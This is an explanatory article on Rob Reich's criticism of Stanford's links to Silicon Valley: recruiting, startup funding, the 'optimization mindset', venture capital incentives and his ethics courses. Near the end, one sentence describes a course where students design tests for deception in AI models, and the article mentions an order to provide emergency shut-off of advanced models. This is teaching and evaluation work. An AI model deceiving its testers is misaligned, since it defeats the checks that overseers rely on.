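# Rob Reich's criticism of Stanford's ties to Silicon Valley and startup culture

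## Who Rob Reich is and how Stanford is tied to the technology industry

Rob Reich (not Robert Reich, the former US labor secretary) is a political philosopher at Stanford University who criticizes how closely the university works with the technology industry. Stanford is in Silicon Valley, the part of northern California south of San Francisco where Google, Apple and Facebook grew, and its graduates have founded, staffed and financed many of the companies there. Reich argues that Stanford supplies the industry with founders and engineers without asking enough about what they will build and for whom. He makes this argument at greatest length in *System Error* (2021), which he wrote with the computer scientist Mehran Sahami and the political scientist Jeremy Weinstein.

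Reich earned a doctorate in education and a master's in philosophy at Stanford in 1998 and joined the faculty the same year, according to the CV on his Stanford page (Reich, 2026). He wrote about schools and then charity before turning to technology. In *Just Giving* (2018), he treated large-scale philanthropy as a form of power in which a rich donor decides which public purposes deserve money, answers to no voter for the choice, and usually gets a tax deduction for it. He later made a similar complaint about startups, that private money settles questions he thinks the public should decide.

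Since 2023 Reich has held a chair in the social ethics of science and technology. He directed Stanford's Center for Ethics in Society for eight years, and he is associate director of the Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), a post he held from 2018 to 2023 and took up again in 2026. In between he went on leave to advise the US AI Safety Institute, a federal body for testing advanced AI models. His Stanford HAI profile page, *Rob Reich*, lists a paper in which he and Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley advise California on carrying out its transparency law for the most capable AI systems. In September 2026 the state's governor, Gavin Newsom, named him to a group of four experts advising on a new executive order. Pinney (2026) reported in October, in *Professor Rob Reich to serve on Newsom's AI advisory group*, that the order is meant to bring independent oversight of AI companies and an emergency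 shut-off for their most advanced models. Reich earned his doctorate at Stanford and has worked there for nearly three decades, so he criticises the university as an insider.

### Recruiting, startups and money

Students meet the industry early. In 2019 The Ringer, an American sports and culture site, described a January career fair held between two campus buildings named after William Hewlett and David Packard, the alumni who founded Hewlett-Packard. To take part, companies had to belong to the Computer Forum, the Stanford organisation that manages recruiting by technology firms, and membership cost $21,000 a year. Because of the fee, the fairs tended to attract only the best-known firms. In 2018, the average starting salary for graduates in computer science and electrical engineering was $114,000.

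The $21,000 figure dates from 2019, but the Stanford Computer Forum still reserved its career fairs for affiliates in 2025–26, according to its *Career Fair* page. The forum also arranges interviews on campus for members, posts their job listings and puts them in touch with more than 1,000 students. For an additional fee, a member can send one of its own researchers to work in a professor's group for an extended period, with an office in the laboratory. Employers of every kind can also buy a membership from Stanford Career Education, the general careers office. In 2025–26, this included books of résumés from students who had attended the office's fairs and agreed to share them. One tier in an earlier price list cost $2,000. Many American universities charge employers for this sort of access, but Stanford stands out because one industry has its own channel.

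Critics call the result a talent pipeline, a regular route from a university into one industry's jobs and startups. Activists at Stanford were using the pipeline image before *System Error* was published. At the January 2019 fair, members of an activist group, Students for the Liberation of All Peoples, handed out flyers against a "racist tech pipeline" and urged students not to work for Amazon or Salesforce, which had commercial ties to US immigration and border agencies. Two of the activists told The Ringer that campus police had escorted them out under threat of arrest. A Stanford spokesperson said they had been disruptive and had chosen to leave after being offered the chance to protest outside.

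Stanford people have started more than 6,000 companies, including Hewlett-Packard, Google and Netflix, according to The Ringer. That total goes back at least to 1939, includes companies that failed, and doesn't measure how much the university contributed to any of them. It also doesn't show that students usually start companies when they graduate. One of the 71 seniors who answered the survey behind The Stanford Daily's *Class of 2026 plans to stay in the Bay Area* (2026) was going to work on a company they had founded.

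In 2009, Stanford students set up StartX, an incubator, which is an organisation that helps founders start companies with advice, contacts or money. StartX is legally separate from Stanford and mainly supplies advice and contacts, but for a time the university supplied money. The Stanford Daily's *Stanford-StartX Fund offers support to student startups* (2013) reported that in September 2013 Stanford and its hospitals joined StartX in creating a fund that bought stakes directly in StartX companies. This was venture capital, money invested in young companies in exchange for shares, in the hope that a few will grow enormously. Universities usually invest in startups through outside venture capital firms, which charge fees. Randy Livingston, Stanford's chief financial officer, cited lower fees as an advantage of investing directly.

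Jennifer Alsever (2014), in *An education in entrepreneurship?*, reported investments of $1 million to $2 million a month, plus a grant of $3.6 million over three years to StartX itself. These sums were modest for a university as wealthy as Stanford, but the fund made it a part-owner of companies run by people it was still teaching, which is an odd position for a university whatever the amount.

In January 2019 StartX announced that the fund would make no new investments after June of that year. In The Stanford Daily's *With StartX now financially 'self-sustaining,' University discontinues funding for its startups* (2019), Livingston said this was because StartX could now support itself and Stanford wanted to put its money into its own long-range plan. At the time, the fund was in a legal dispute with MedWhat, one of the companies it had funded, and each side accused the other of breach of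 contract. Livingston said the dispute had no bearing on the decision. By StartX's count, it had guided 650 companies by then.

In 2019, Stanford stopped investing in new companies through its special 2013 fund for StartX companies. The claim that Stanford "invests in its students' startups" is therefore out of date if it refers to that fund. Stanford still puts a small part of its investment capital into startups each year under its policy *University Investments in Start-Up Companies Involving Stanford Personnel*, which also sets guidelines for cases in which Stanford's own people hold shares in the same companies.

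### Presidents, professors and guest lecturers

Some of Stanford's leaders have had personal ties to the technology industry. John Hennessy, a computer scientist and Stanford's president from 2000 to 2016, served on Google's board while Google was becoming one of the largest employers in the valley, and by 2019 he was chairman of its parent company, Alphabet. His successor, the neuroscientist Marc Tessier-Lavigne, had made a fortune from companies that grew out of his research. Stefan Collini (2026), in *Silicon Valley's "Get Rich University"*, a review of the former student journalist Theo Baker's memoir of Stanford, repeats Baker's estimate that this fortune was more than $500 million. Collini also reports Baker's view that much of Stanford's rise stems from a decision in the 1970s to own the patents on what its staff and students invent. If that is right, the university had a direct stake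 in the commercial success of campus research long before StartX existed.

Reich's co-author Sahami has close ties to the technology industry. According to the *System Error* website, he joined Google in its start-up days, recruited by co-founder Sergey Brin, and returned to Stanford as a professor in 2007. When the book came out, he was advising startups and was a limited partner in several venture capital funds, meaning that he had invested in them but did not run them. In 2023 his title as chair of the computer science department included the name of Tencent, the Chinese technology company. His case shows how ordinary such connections are on the Stanford faculty. They don't disqualify him as a critic, and they may well let him see things that Reich cannot.

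Founders and investors also came to campus to teach. In 2015 Reid Hoffman, the founder of LinkedIn, introduced a computer science course called Blitzscaling, on how to build very large companies very fast. Its guest speakers included Elizabeth Holmes, who had dropped out of Stanford to start the blood-testing company Theranos, then worth $9 billion on paper and later exposed as a fraud. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook was an annual guest in Stanford's introductory programming course, which Sahami and others taught. By 2021 the course drew nearly 1,500 students a year, so a guest could reach a large share of Stanford's undergraduates. Vinamrata Singal, who graduated in 2016 and heard Zuckerberg in her first year, told The Ringer that the visit felt surreal and made her want to continue with computer science.

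Some visitors from industry did not promote it. Alex Stamos, Facebook's chief security officer, clashed with the company's executives over how much to disclose about Russian political interference on the platform. He left in 2018 and went to Stanford to teach students about the abuse of technology.

### From 70 degrees to the largest major

Until quite recently, few Stanford undergraduates majored in computer science. In 2007 the university awarded 70 bachelor's degrees in the subject, fewer than the 92 in English. The next year the department replaced its single programme with specialised tracks such as graphics and artificial intelligence. Sahami, who helped with the redesign, later said the department had wanted to show that "computer science isn't just sitting in a cube all day". The redesign came just after the iPhone had opened a market for apps, and as the economy recovered from the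 2008 recession, investors went looking for the next Google.

Enrolment in Stanford's computer science major rose by about 350 percent between 2008 and 2016, according to Sahami in The Stanford Daily's *16% of seniors are CS majors. How did we get here?* (2023). Human biology was the bigger major until 2013–14, according to The Stanford Daily's *Stanford in the 2010s*. In 2022 about 16 percent of bachelor's degrees were in computer science, more than in any other field. Stanford awards a little over 1,800 bachelor's degrees in a normal year, by the count in The Stanford Daily's *Data from The Farm* (2025), so that is roughly 290 people. Many students outside the major also studied the subject. The Ringer reported that by 2014 some 90 percent of undergraduates were taking at least one computer science course.

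Stanford awarded 324 bachelor's degrees in the humanities and arts in 2003–04 and 143 in 2025–26, while the total number of degrees rose, according to Annika Sirtori's *Stanford sees decline in humanities majors* (2026). Jeff Schwegman, an assistant dean who has worked since 2014 on drawing students to these subjects, told Sirtori that Stanford students are wary of fields without a career "escalator". They have spent their school years working towards one clear goal, admission, and once they are in they look for another path that is just as clear. Computer science, with its established internships and recruiting, is the safe default for anyone undecided. If Schwegman is right, the pipeline draws in students who never particularly wanted to build technology.

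The newest figures break the pattern. Hannah Bensen (2026), in *Fewer computer science students graduate from Stanford. What comes next?*, reported 70 fewer bachelor's degrees in computer science in 2026 than in 2025, a fall of almost 14 percent. Her numbers imply about 500 such degrees in 2025, whereas Collini, following Baker, gives 341, against 21 in history, so the two counts must use different definitions. Sahami called the fall natural variation, but it fits a national decline. Fortune (2026) reported that undergraduate enrolment in computing at four-year institutions was 8.4 percent lower in spring 2026 than a year earlier. One year's graduates are too few to establish a trend, and they chose their major some years before graduating.

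### "Get Rich U." and the road to System Error

Others worried about Stanford's ties to the technology industry before Reich did. In 2012 the journalist Ken Auletta published "Get Rich U.", a *New Yorker* article about Stanford and Silicon Valley. In The Stanford Review's *The New Yorker Takes a Stab at Stanford*, a student reviewer found the article more nuanced than its headline and took its subject to be the conflict between a Silicon Valley mindset and the ideals of a liberal arts education. Many of Auletta's interviewees thought something was being lost. Another student piece, The Stanford Review's *Is Stanford Detracting From its Sole Purpose?*, highlighted Auletta's account of Frederick Terman, an electrical engineering professor who had fostered students' interest in radio and electronics generations earlier.

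The *New Yorker* followed up with a blog post, "The End of Stanford?". *A few thoughts on the New Yorker piece*, a student column in The Stanford Daily, dismissed the post as old money fretting about the newly rich. Complaints about business in American universities are much older than Silicon Valley. Collini recalls that the social theorist Thorstein Veblen devoted a book to them in 1918.

By the time Reich took up the subject, the industry's reputation had suffered from the techlash, the public turn against large technology companies in the late 2010s. Russian propagandists had used Facebook during the 2016 presidential election. The Cambridge Analytica scandal over Facebook's carelessness with its users' data followed in 2018, and that November 20,000 Google workers walked out over a payoff to an executive accused of sexual harassment. At Stanford, Nichelle Hall, a computer science student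 who had once thought of Google as the ideal place to work, turned down an on-site interview at the company, partly because of its project for a censored search engine in China. It is hard to say how many others did the same. Google told The Ringer that it had seen no fall in recruits from Stanford, and students wondered whether fewer of their friends were going to Facebook or whether they had merely stopped boasting about it.

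In those same months, Reich, Sahami, Weinstein and the research fellow Hilary Cohen were meeting to plan a new version of the computer science department's ethics course. Weinstein had worked in the Obama White House on how governments use new technology before he returned to Stanford in 2015. The three professors taught the course together from early 2019 and published the book *System Error* in 2021. On the book's website, Reich and colleagues say it explains how the large technology companies sacrificed basic human values to an obsession with optimization and efficiency, and what can be done to change course.

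## Reich's case: what Stanford rewards, teaches and funds

Reich, Sahami and Weinstein argue that Stanford admires students who start companies, and that its technical courses train students to maximise whatever they can measure. Venture capitalists, they say, then back the few products that might reach hundreds of millions of people. If the three professors are right, a small group with one kind of training makes choices for everybody else. Reich has argued for parts of this on his own, but the part about investors comes mostly from their book, so it should be credited to all three.

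### Whom the campus celebrates

The *New Yorker*'s "Stanford Takes on the Techlash" (October 2021) reports that in 2015 a Stanford freshman asked for a nondisclosure agreement before he would describe his startup ideas. Founders use these contracts, which forbid listeners to pass on what they hear, to stop rivals from copying them. The request shows that he already thought of himself as a founder in his first year, but he was only one student and probably an extreme one.

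In *System Error*, Reich and his co-authors describe a "moneymaking pipeline from Stanford to Silicon Valley" and students who rarely asked whose problems they were solving or who would lose out. The passage appears on the website of InApps, a software vendor. Weinstein gave an example on a Nonprofit Quarterly podcast in October 2021. When he asked undergraduates how they would define the public interest, one replied that they were a member of the public, so whatever was in their own interest was in the public interest.

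At an event in September 2021, the three professors admitted that Stanford's habit of promoting disruption had contributed to the industry's problems. According to a paraphrase in the Computer History Museum's *Rebooting Big Tech* (2021), Reich said he would like to celebrate civic technologists instead of young founders whose technologies do nothing for the public good. By a civic technologist he means someone who learns technical skills mainly to help other people, not to get rich from a startup. A founder whose main aim is to help others can still fit this definition, and Reich told Nonprofit Quarterly that he and his colleagues welcome private innovation.

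Stanford students admired whistleblowers as well as founders. By 2019, two years before Reich made his remark, the techlash had changed whom at least some of them looked up to. The Ringer described a packed auditorium in which Tyler Shultz and Erika Cheung, who had helped to expose the fraud at Theranos, spoke about what they had seen at the company. Students queued afterwards to take selfies with them. Kendall Costello, a junior who attended, had idolised Elizabeth Holmes in high school and imagined working for her.

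### Swartz and Browder

*System Error* opens with Aaron Swartz, Reich's model of a civic technologist. At 14 Swartz helped write a version of RSS, a format that lets people follow many websites in one feed. He also worked on Creative Commons, licences that authors can use to let others reuse their work. He later campaigned against a US copyright bill he thought would restrict free speech online. In 2010 he used the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) network to download academic articles in bulk from JSTOR, a subscription library, because he believed publicly useful research should be open to everyone. Federal prosecutors charged him with 13 crimes, and he faced up to 35 years in prison. He took his own life in January 2013.

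Reich and his colleagues contrast him with another Stanford student, Joshua Browder, who founded DoNotPay. Its chatbot helped drivers appeal against parking tickets, which Browder called a "tax on the most vulnerable". Reich and his colleagues reply that fines keep drivers away from fire hydrants and out of spaces for disabled people, and help pay for public services. They say that Browder is not a bad person, but that his fellow students, professors and investors encouraged his ambition and nobody pressed him to think about the wider effects.

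Swartz was a founder too, which makes the contrast less clean. Quartz's *When Aaron Swartz met Paul Graham his life–and the entire internet–changed forever* reports that he arrived at Stanford in 2004 and found his classes boring and his fellow students insufficiently serious. At the end of his first year he applied to a summer programme for founders run by the programmer and investor Paul Graham. He left Stanford and joined the first group of companies at Graham's incubator, Y Combinator, in 2005. His startup, Infogami, soon became part of Reddit, which the publisher Condé Nast bought. Palladium's *One of You* describes how Condé Nast fired him and how he turned to activism with some of the proceeds. His civic work had begun years before, but startup money helped pay for the later part. *Fast Company* ran its excerpt from the book under a headline about "two Stanford-students-turned-founders",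 which is listed on System Error's *In The Media* page.

This doesn't contradict Reich's definition, since he never said that a civic technologist must avoid startups. But Swartz and Browder are weak evidence about Stanford. Swartz left after a year and thought little of the place. Browder launched DoNotPay the summer before he enrolled, according to *Inside the claims against DoNotPay's Joshua Browder*, a long investigation in the American Bar Association's magazine, the ABA Journal, so Stanford can't have given him the idea. It may have given him encouragement and an audience, and its alumni magazine interviewed him in 2016.

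It's also debatable whether Browder belongs on the wrong side of the contrast. His parking chatbot was free. He later promised help for homeless people applying for public housing and for refugees seeking asylum, and in 2020 the bar association gave DoNotPay an award for widening access to legal services. *Reboot Required*, a review in the Washington Free Beacon, argues that DoNotPay is an odd target for a book about democracy because it helped ordinary citizens through an infuriating process. The objection is a good one, because people already had the right to appeal against a ticket and Browder only made it easier to use. If a city depends on people not using that right, the fault is partly in how the city raises its money.

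Reich and his co-authors relied on a profile for the claim that DoNotPay had beaten 160,000 tickets and cost cities $4 million. David Colarusso, a legal technologist, compared Browder's claims with official British figures in 2017 and could not reconcile them. Kathryn Tewson, a paralegal, reached the same conclusion in 2023 after checking records from London and New York. Colarusso says Browder refused to share his data, and Browder accused Colarusso and his editor, Sam Glover, of trying to defame him. If Colarusso and Tewson are right, cities lost much less money to DoNotPay than Reich and his co-authors feared.

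DoNotPay later got into trouble for a different reason. It had begun to advertise itself as "the world's first robot lawyer", and in September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, accused it of deceiving customers. The agency alleged that the company had not tested whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer and had hired no lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. In January 2025 the FTC (2025) voted 5–0 to approve a final order that required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. The order also bars the company from claiming to perform like a real lawyer without evidence. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

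Reich and his co-authors worried about a product that worked too well, whereas the FTC complained that the product didn't do what customers had paid for, so the FTC case doesn't vindicate their passage about parking tickets. The case does lend some support to Reich's remark about whom people celebrate. Glover had Colarusso's findings in 2017 and decided not to publish them, partly because he wasn't sure his legal website should run an investigation of a young founder. Admiration for founders can protect them from ordinary checking, although here the admirers were lawyers and journalists more than anyone at Stanford.

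### The optimization mindset

When Reich began work on the book, he expected to have to master subjects such as machine learning. He decided he needed to understand how technologists think, and described their habit of mind as "incessant optimization", according to Unfinished's *The internet needs new systems that aren’t only centered around efficiency*. He and his co-authors call this the optimization mindset, the tendency to treat life and politics as problems of maximising something measurable.

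Optimization is a respectable and useful technique. An engineer picks a quantity, writes down the limits, and looks for the option that makes the quantity as large or as small as possible. Reich and his coauthors discuss a classic exercise, the travelling salesman problem, in which a student gets a list of cities and the distances between them and has to find the shortest route that visits each city once and returns home. Students are given the goal, and the course doesn't cover whether the salesman should make the trip at all.

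In an interview for Stanford HAI's *Rebooting the System* (2021), Reich said that optimization has its place, but that computer science and engineering courses teach students this mindset early, and that they often come to see everything through it. He and his co-authors report in Time that one of their Stanford colleagues tells students that everything in life is an optimization problem. Their example is Soylent, a powdered meal replacement. Its inventor, a software engineer, had concluded that shopping, cooking and washing up were an inefficient way to get nutrients, but he had not considered that most people also eat for pleasure and company.

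Reich's more serious example than Soylent, which nobody has to drink, is Facebook. The company wanted to connect people, but connection is hard to count, so it measured success mainly by the number of people on the platform. A lonely man who opened an account and spent his evenings reading strangers' quarrels would add as much to that number as someone who found an old friend there. Staff who have to raise the number therefore have a strong incentive to find new users, but little incentive to ask whether existing users benefit.

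In a 2016 internal memo, Facebook vice president Andrew Bosworth wrote, "The best products don't win. The ones everyone use win." He also argued that anything that connected more people more often was good in itself. Reich and his co-authors call the user count a bad proxy, meaning a number that stands in for a goal and then replaces it.

A company can also achieve the right goal and still do harm, which the authors call a "success disaster". Factory farmers wanted cheaper meat and got it. A chicken that once took 55 days to raise now takes 35, but pollution and the risk of new diseases have increased. Social networks connected billions of people, and the companies running them then had to decide what to do about hate speech and misinformation. A better measure of connection would not settle that question, because people want both free speech and protection from abuse, and someone has to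 choose how much of one to give up for the other. Engineers make that choice when they decide what their system should maximise, even if they never discuss it in those terms.

Reich told Stanford HAI that people who are used to looking for the best solution see democratic institutions as slow and badly designed, and become sceptical or even cynical about them. He thinks they misunderstand what the institutions are for. Citizens disagree about how to live, so they don't agree on what a government should maximise. Elections and legislatures give them a fair way to settle disagreements for the time being and change their minds later. A parliament that takes two years over a privacy law may be finding out what people are willing to accept.

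Reich saw this impatience with democracy at a small dinner in a Silicon Valley hotel, where founders, investors and researchers discussed setting up a new state devoted to scientific and technical progress. When he asked whether it would be a democracy, the answer was no, because democracy "is too slow, and it holds science back." The guests wanted "a beneficent technocrat" in charge.

The dinner is good evidence that some powerful people in technology think this way, but poor evidence that their university courses taught them to. A rich founder has other reasons to dislike regulators, and Sahami pointed in Nonprofit Quarterly to Silicon Valley's libertarianism, which has little to do with algorithms. Young people may also choose computer science because they already like problems with one right answer. Separating these causes would require following computer science students through their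 degrees and comparing them with students of other subjects. Reich relies on what he has seen as a teacher, which is some evidence but can't settle the question.

Some students reject the description. A critic in the Stanford Review complained that the slides for the ethics course Reich helped to create portray engineers as naively believing that progress is an end in itself. Engineers do deal with conflicting goals all the time. A bridge designer, for example, has to make the bridge both cheap and safe. But the designer has to meet a legal safety standard, while Facebook's staff largely wrote their own rules for what three billion people could post. Reich's argument is strongest when he applies it to companies that largely write their own rules.

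The *Free Beacon* reviewer argued that governments can be just as single-minded, citing Lorena Gonzalez, a California legislator who pushed through a change in the employment status of Uber and Lyft drivers despite protests from many of them. Whether or not the example is fair to Gonzalez, politicians pursued one goal at the expense of others long before anyone taught computer science, so technical education can strengthen the habit but can hardly be its only source.

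### What investors want

Reich and colleagues blame both the incentives of venture capital and narrow computer science teaching. An invented example, which ignores fees, shows how those incentives work. A $100 million fund puts $5 million into each of 20 companies and aims to return $300 million to its investors. Ten companies fail and return nothing. Nine return only the original stake, for a total of $45 million. The last company has to return the remaining $255 million, or 51 times the fund's investment in it.

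If that last company returned ten times the stake, its founders could rightly be proud, but the fund would get $50 million from it and $95 million in all, less than it started with. With two big winners instead of one, each would still have to return $130 million, or 26 times the stake. Because the fund owns only part of each company, a single winner would have to be worth about $1.3 billion if the fund held a fifth of it when the fund sold.

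The investors don't know in advance which of the 20 companies will win, so they want each one to look as if it could. That rules out a lot of worthwhile work. A scheduling program for the clinics of one rural county might save patients hours of waiting and earn its makers a decent living, but it could never return $255 million. A company can sometimes grow that much without a mass audience, for example by selling a drug for a rare disease. But an extra software user usually costs very little to serve, so the obvious way for a software company to become enormous is to sign up as many people as possible.

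Venture capital bears on Reich's worry about democracy because it pays for products to reach more people. A founder with odd ideas about parking does little harm with 200 customers. When a product reaches a whole country, Reich and colleagues argue, its designers impose their values on people who never chose them. Investors can contribute to this without holding any view about those values, because they fund the growth of whatever the founders choose to build.

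This expectation reaches students in several ways. They could encounter it in Hoffman's Blitzscaling course and, for some years, in Stanford's fund for StartX companies. Investors also approach students directly, perhaps because shares are cheapest before anyone else has heard of the founder. Bateman and Baker (2026), in *Is Silicon Valley Corrupting Stanford?*, discuss an unofficial pipeline between Silicon Valley investors and the university's top students, a "Stanford within Stanford". Students who want to meet these investors will soon learn to describe their project as something the whole world could use.

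People who like startups have noticed the effect too. In a piece for BASES, Stanford's student entrepreneurship group, the writer argues that venture capitalists now have more money than good founders to give it to. The writer says this has filled the campus business clubs with people who chase prestige and go to dinners instead of working on their ideas. Although the writer wants better startups and Reich wants different heroes, they agree that investors' money has changed what students admire.

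Holmes expressed this attitude onstage in 2015, when she said, as The Ringer reported, that anyone who makes a backup plan has already accepted failure. A founder who would settle for a modest success is a bad investment for a fund that needs one company in 20 to multiply its money 51 times, even though most people would call a backup plan prudent.

Talk of getting rich was common well before the present boom. Sahami remembers interviewing at a small startup in the late 1990s, just after graduate school. One of the founders had no questions for him and told him they were all going to be rich. Asked on the podcast what he would say to the founder now, Sahami suggested asking, "What matters to you other than money?"

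### Stanford's share of the blame

Most of Reich's harshest remarks are about the industry. He called Mark Zuckerberg the unelected governor, even the dictator, of what more than three billion people can say online. He compared the big technology companies to older teenagers who have discovered their power but whose brains are still developing. He says less about Stanford in particular. He wants people to celebrate different graduates, and he and his co-authors accept that the university's enthusiasm for disruption did some damage. His statement about the optimization mindset applies to computer science and engineering education in general.

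Reich infers that Stanford encourages certain attitudes, that its graduates take them into companies, and that the companies then build products that harm the public. Each step is plausible, but Facebook, his main example, fits the first one badly because Zuckerberg and Bosworth both studied at Harvard. They may have picked up these attitudes in their courses, in which case computer science departments everywhere share the blame, and Stanford stands out mainly because it sends so many people into the industry. Or they may have picked them up from investors and colleagues in California, as a Stanford graduate also could after leaving the university.

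Weinstein described Stanford as a microcosm of what is happening across technology. His version is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on the university having started it, but it also gives critics less reason to expect that changing Stanford would change the industry.

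## What Reich thinks a university owes the public

Reich and Sahami write in *CS182*, the syllabus for their winter 2025–26 ethics course, that Stanford has a "special responsibility" to study the ethics of new technology because it is a seedbed of Silicon Valley. They want students to ask, "What am I enabling others to do?" An engineer who never asks this can blame every harm on whoever used the product. Most of what Reich wants from Stanford is this kind of teaching.

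### What students should learn

Reich wants students to see the values in their own designs. Sahami gave an example in 2018, when KQED, a public broadcaster in San Francisco, watched the three professors plan the course. He doesn't mind if people in a supermarket queue see what is in his basket, but a company that combines the records of all his shopping knows things he would expect to keep private. The engineer who combines those records has made a decision about privacy, even if they thought they were only deciding how to store data. Reich expected part of his job to be reminding students that privacy was worth caring about.

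He also thinks computing needs professional ethics, standards that an occupation sets and enforces for its members, as medicine does. At the Computer History Museum event in 2021, he argued that companies can't leave ethics to their lawyers, a chief ethics officer or each employee's conscience. In 2022 he told Stanford HAI that the norms of AI research are immature compared with those of medicine and law. Shared norms would help an engineer who refuses to build something, because she could cite a rule of her profession and her manager would know that the next engineer might refuse too.

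Medicine is a hard model for a university to copy in training programmers. A doctor has a patient whose interests come first, and a medical board can take away her licence. A programmer works for an employer, never meets most of the people her work affects, and needs no licence. Students in Reich and Sahami's course start with the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body for computer scientists, but Stanford can't enforce the code after they graduate, and someone who breaks it can carry on programming.

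Reich gives two reasons for drawing technologists from a wider range of people. He said on the Nonprofit Quarterly podcast that the industry's enormous wealth goes mainly to white men and that more people should have a chance at it. He also expects people with different lives to try to solve different problems. Stanford can help by keeping its introductory courses from weeding out students who arrive with little preparation. Sahami said on the same podcast that men and women took the first programming course in almost equal numbers, but that about two-thirds of the students in the major were men. Women tended to take the course later, sometimes too late to complete the major, and a university can do something about that. Whether the products would change is less certain, because a founder of any background who wants venture capital still has to promise a huge market.

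Reich's last demand is that students accept democratic decisions about technology, including slow ones. In *Ethics, Public Policy, and Technological Change*, their slides for a class in March 2026, Reich and Sahami wrote, "Delayed regulation is a feature, not a bug." They meant that new technologies have usually reached the market before governments regulated them. Weinstein, who is less patient, told Costello that governments should test technologies before they grow so large that everyone feels the harm. The two views are compatible for most software, but they are harder to reconcile when the first serious accident could be very large.

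In November 2026 Reich spoke with Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September, saying that it and its rival OpenAI were moving too fast. Coxon wants governments to slow them down. *Former Anthropic researcher urges AI development slowdown* (Grayson, 2026), which calls Reich "Robert", reports that about 200 people attended the conversation, which Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI sponsored. Coxon called political activism "kind of cringe", and Reich asked whether he would prefer a benevolent technocrat in charge. "Yeah, ideally," Coxon said, though he added that activism looked necessary. The founders at Reich's hotel dinner had wanted a technocrat to speed science up, while Coxon would like one to slow AI down, so impatience with democracy isn't limited to people who want fewer rules.

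Reich also asked Coxon what career advice he would give students. Coxon said that technically minded students had about a year to contribute at the leading AI companies before AI took over its own improvement, and after that "it's all politics for all of us". This is only his forecast, but if it is even roughly right, today's computer science students will need to understand policy sooner than they expected.

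### The course

Reich told KQED in 2018, "I'm tired of having engineers figure stuff out on our behalf." Stanford had taught computing ethics since the 1980s, but Sahami said such courses were usually philosophy or policy with a little technology, or engineering with a little ethics. Reich, Sahami and Weinstein wanted a course that combined the subjects properly.

About 300 students enrolled in 2019, including majors in history, philosophy and biology, according to The Ringer. Two years later Sahami told Jordan, in *Charting an Ethical Course for Technology’s Future*, that well over half came from computer science. Introductory programming was a prerequisite, and every student wrote code, a philosophy paper and a policy memo. Reich said the philosophy paper scared the computer scientists, while philosophy and political science students struggled with coding exercises that the computer scientists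 called a breeze. Sahami said most students reported learning the most from the philosophy paper.

The original four units covered algorithms that make decisions about people; data and privacy; autonomous systems; and free speech on private platforms. In the privacy unit, students looked at the data Stanford collects about them, which Reich called "a staggering amount". In the autonomous systems unit, they wrote rules for driverless vehicles on campus.

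The criminal justice exercise best shows what Reich means by values in a design. It draws on the case of Eric Loomis, a Wisconsin man whose prison sentence depended partly on a private company's secret program for predicting who will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica concluded that the program was biased against black defendants, who were disproportionately likely to get high risk scores. Students build their own risk-assessment algorithm from real criminal records and then test whether it is fair.

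"Fair" has several meanings. Say police will rearrest 50 of 100 people in one group and 20 of 100 in another. A program labels 40 people in the first group high risk, of whom 30 are rearrested, and 16 in the second, of whom 12 are rearrested. In both groups, the label is right 75 percent of the time and the program catches 60 percent of the people who are rearrested. But among people who are never rearrested, it wrongly labels 10 of 50 in the first group and 4 of 80 in the second, or 20 percent against 5 percent. As long as the groups have different rearrest rates and the program makes mistakes, its designer can't equalise all three figures, so someone has to decide which kind of unfairness to accept.

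Leaving out race doesn't avoid the problem. In Stanford News' *Stanford tech ethics course urges students to move responsibly* (2019), Reich pointed out that some programmers think fairness means ignoring race, while others think it means including race to make the predictions more accurate. Jonathan Lipman, a student on the course, added that a postal code can reveal race anyway in a segregated city. The records are also flawed, because an arrest is not the same as a crime and police stop and search some groups more often than others.

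When Weinstein asked the 2019 class to choose between cash bail and a risk algorithm, the students split evenly. Californians voted on the same choice the following year and rejected the algorithm. The 2026 reading list includes an article about its defeat.

Reich and Sahami were still teaching the course in winter 2025–26, without Weinstein, and a unit on the most advanced AI systems had replaced the one on autonomous systems. The two coding assignments together count for 20 percent of the grade, the same as the philosophy paper for most students. The opening slides for *CS 182* list a limit of 100 students, but it applies only to a version that also meets a writing requirement, so it doesn't show whether the whole course has grown or shrunk since 2019.

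Reich has added a second course, *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Persily, Reich and colleagues, 2025), which assigns a similar mix of philosophy, policy and technical work. For the technical part, students choose an ability such as deception and design a way to test AI models for it.

### Why one course is not enough

Students can finish a computer science degree without thinking much about any of this. The major has a "Technology in Society" requirement, but Sawyer Birnbaum, a senior, told KQED in 2018 that it was very broad and that the large majority of his fellow students never took a class that forced them to think about ethics. Nichelle Hall, the student who turned down Google, told The Ringer in 2019 that you could arrive at Stanford apathetic about technology's effects and leave the same way "without any effort".

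An audience member at the Computer History Museum event asked whether every computer science degree should include a compulsory ethics course. Reich replied that this was not enough and that ethics had to run through the whole curriculum. This approach, called embedded ethics, teaches ethical questions within technical courses. Students can treat a separate course as just another requirement, and may conclude that ethics is not part of their subject.

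Reich and Sahami have led Stanford's programme since autumn 2020. Postdoctoral fellows work with computer scientists to write lectures, homework and assessments for the core courses, which thousands of undergraduates take each year, according to the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Embedded Ethics*. Harvard started with four courses in 2017 and had reached 9,500 students through 47 courses by spring 2023, according to Stanford HAI's *Teaching Responsible Computer Science* (2023). Modules also suit departments with no room for another course, because they don't replace anything.

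Sahami wants ethics to be "inescapable", but students can skip a lecture wherever it appears in the timetable. About 50 students attended one such session in a course of nearly 200, according to The Harvard Crimson's *What's Going On With Embedded EthiCS?* Attendance wasn't compulsory, and the midterm exam had been two days earlier. Stanford's programme includes graded homework, which is harder to avoid.

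In unSILOed's *Computer Science is Not A Value Neutral Enterprise*, Reich said that no university course will fix the human temptation to cut corners or get ahead unethically. Elizabeth Holmes didn't need a course to know that misleading patients about blood tests is wrong. Reich is more interested in bringing out the values that people follow without noticing. An engineer who sets a program to maximise the time people spend on a website may not realise that she has made a moral choice, and a good teacher can show her.

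### What the studies measured

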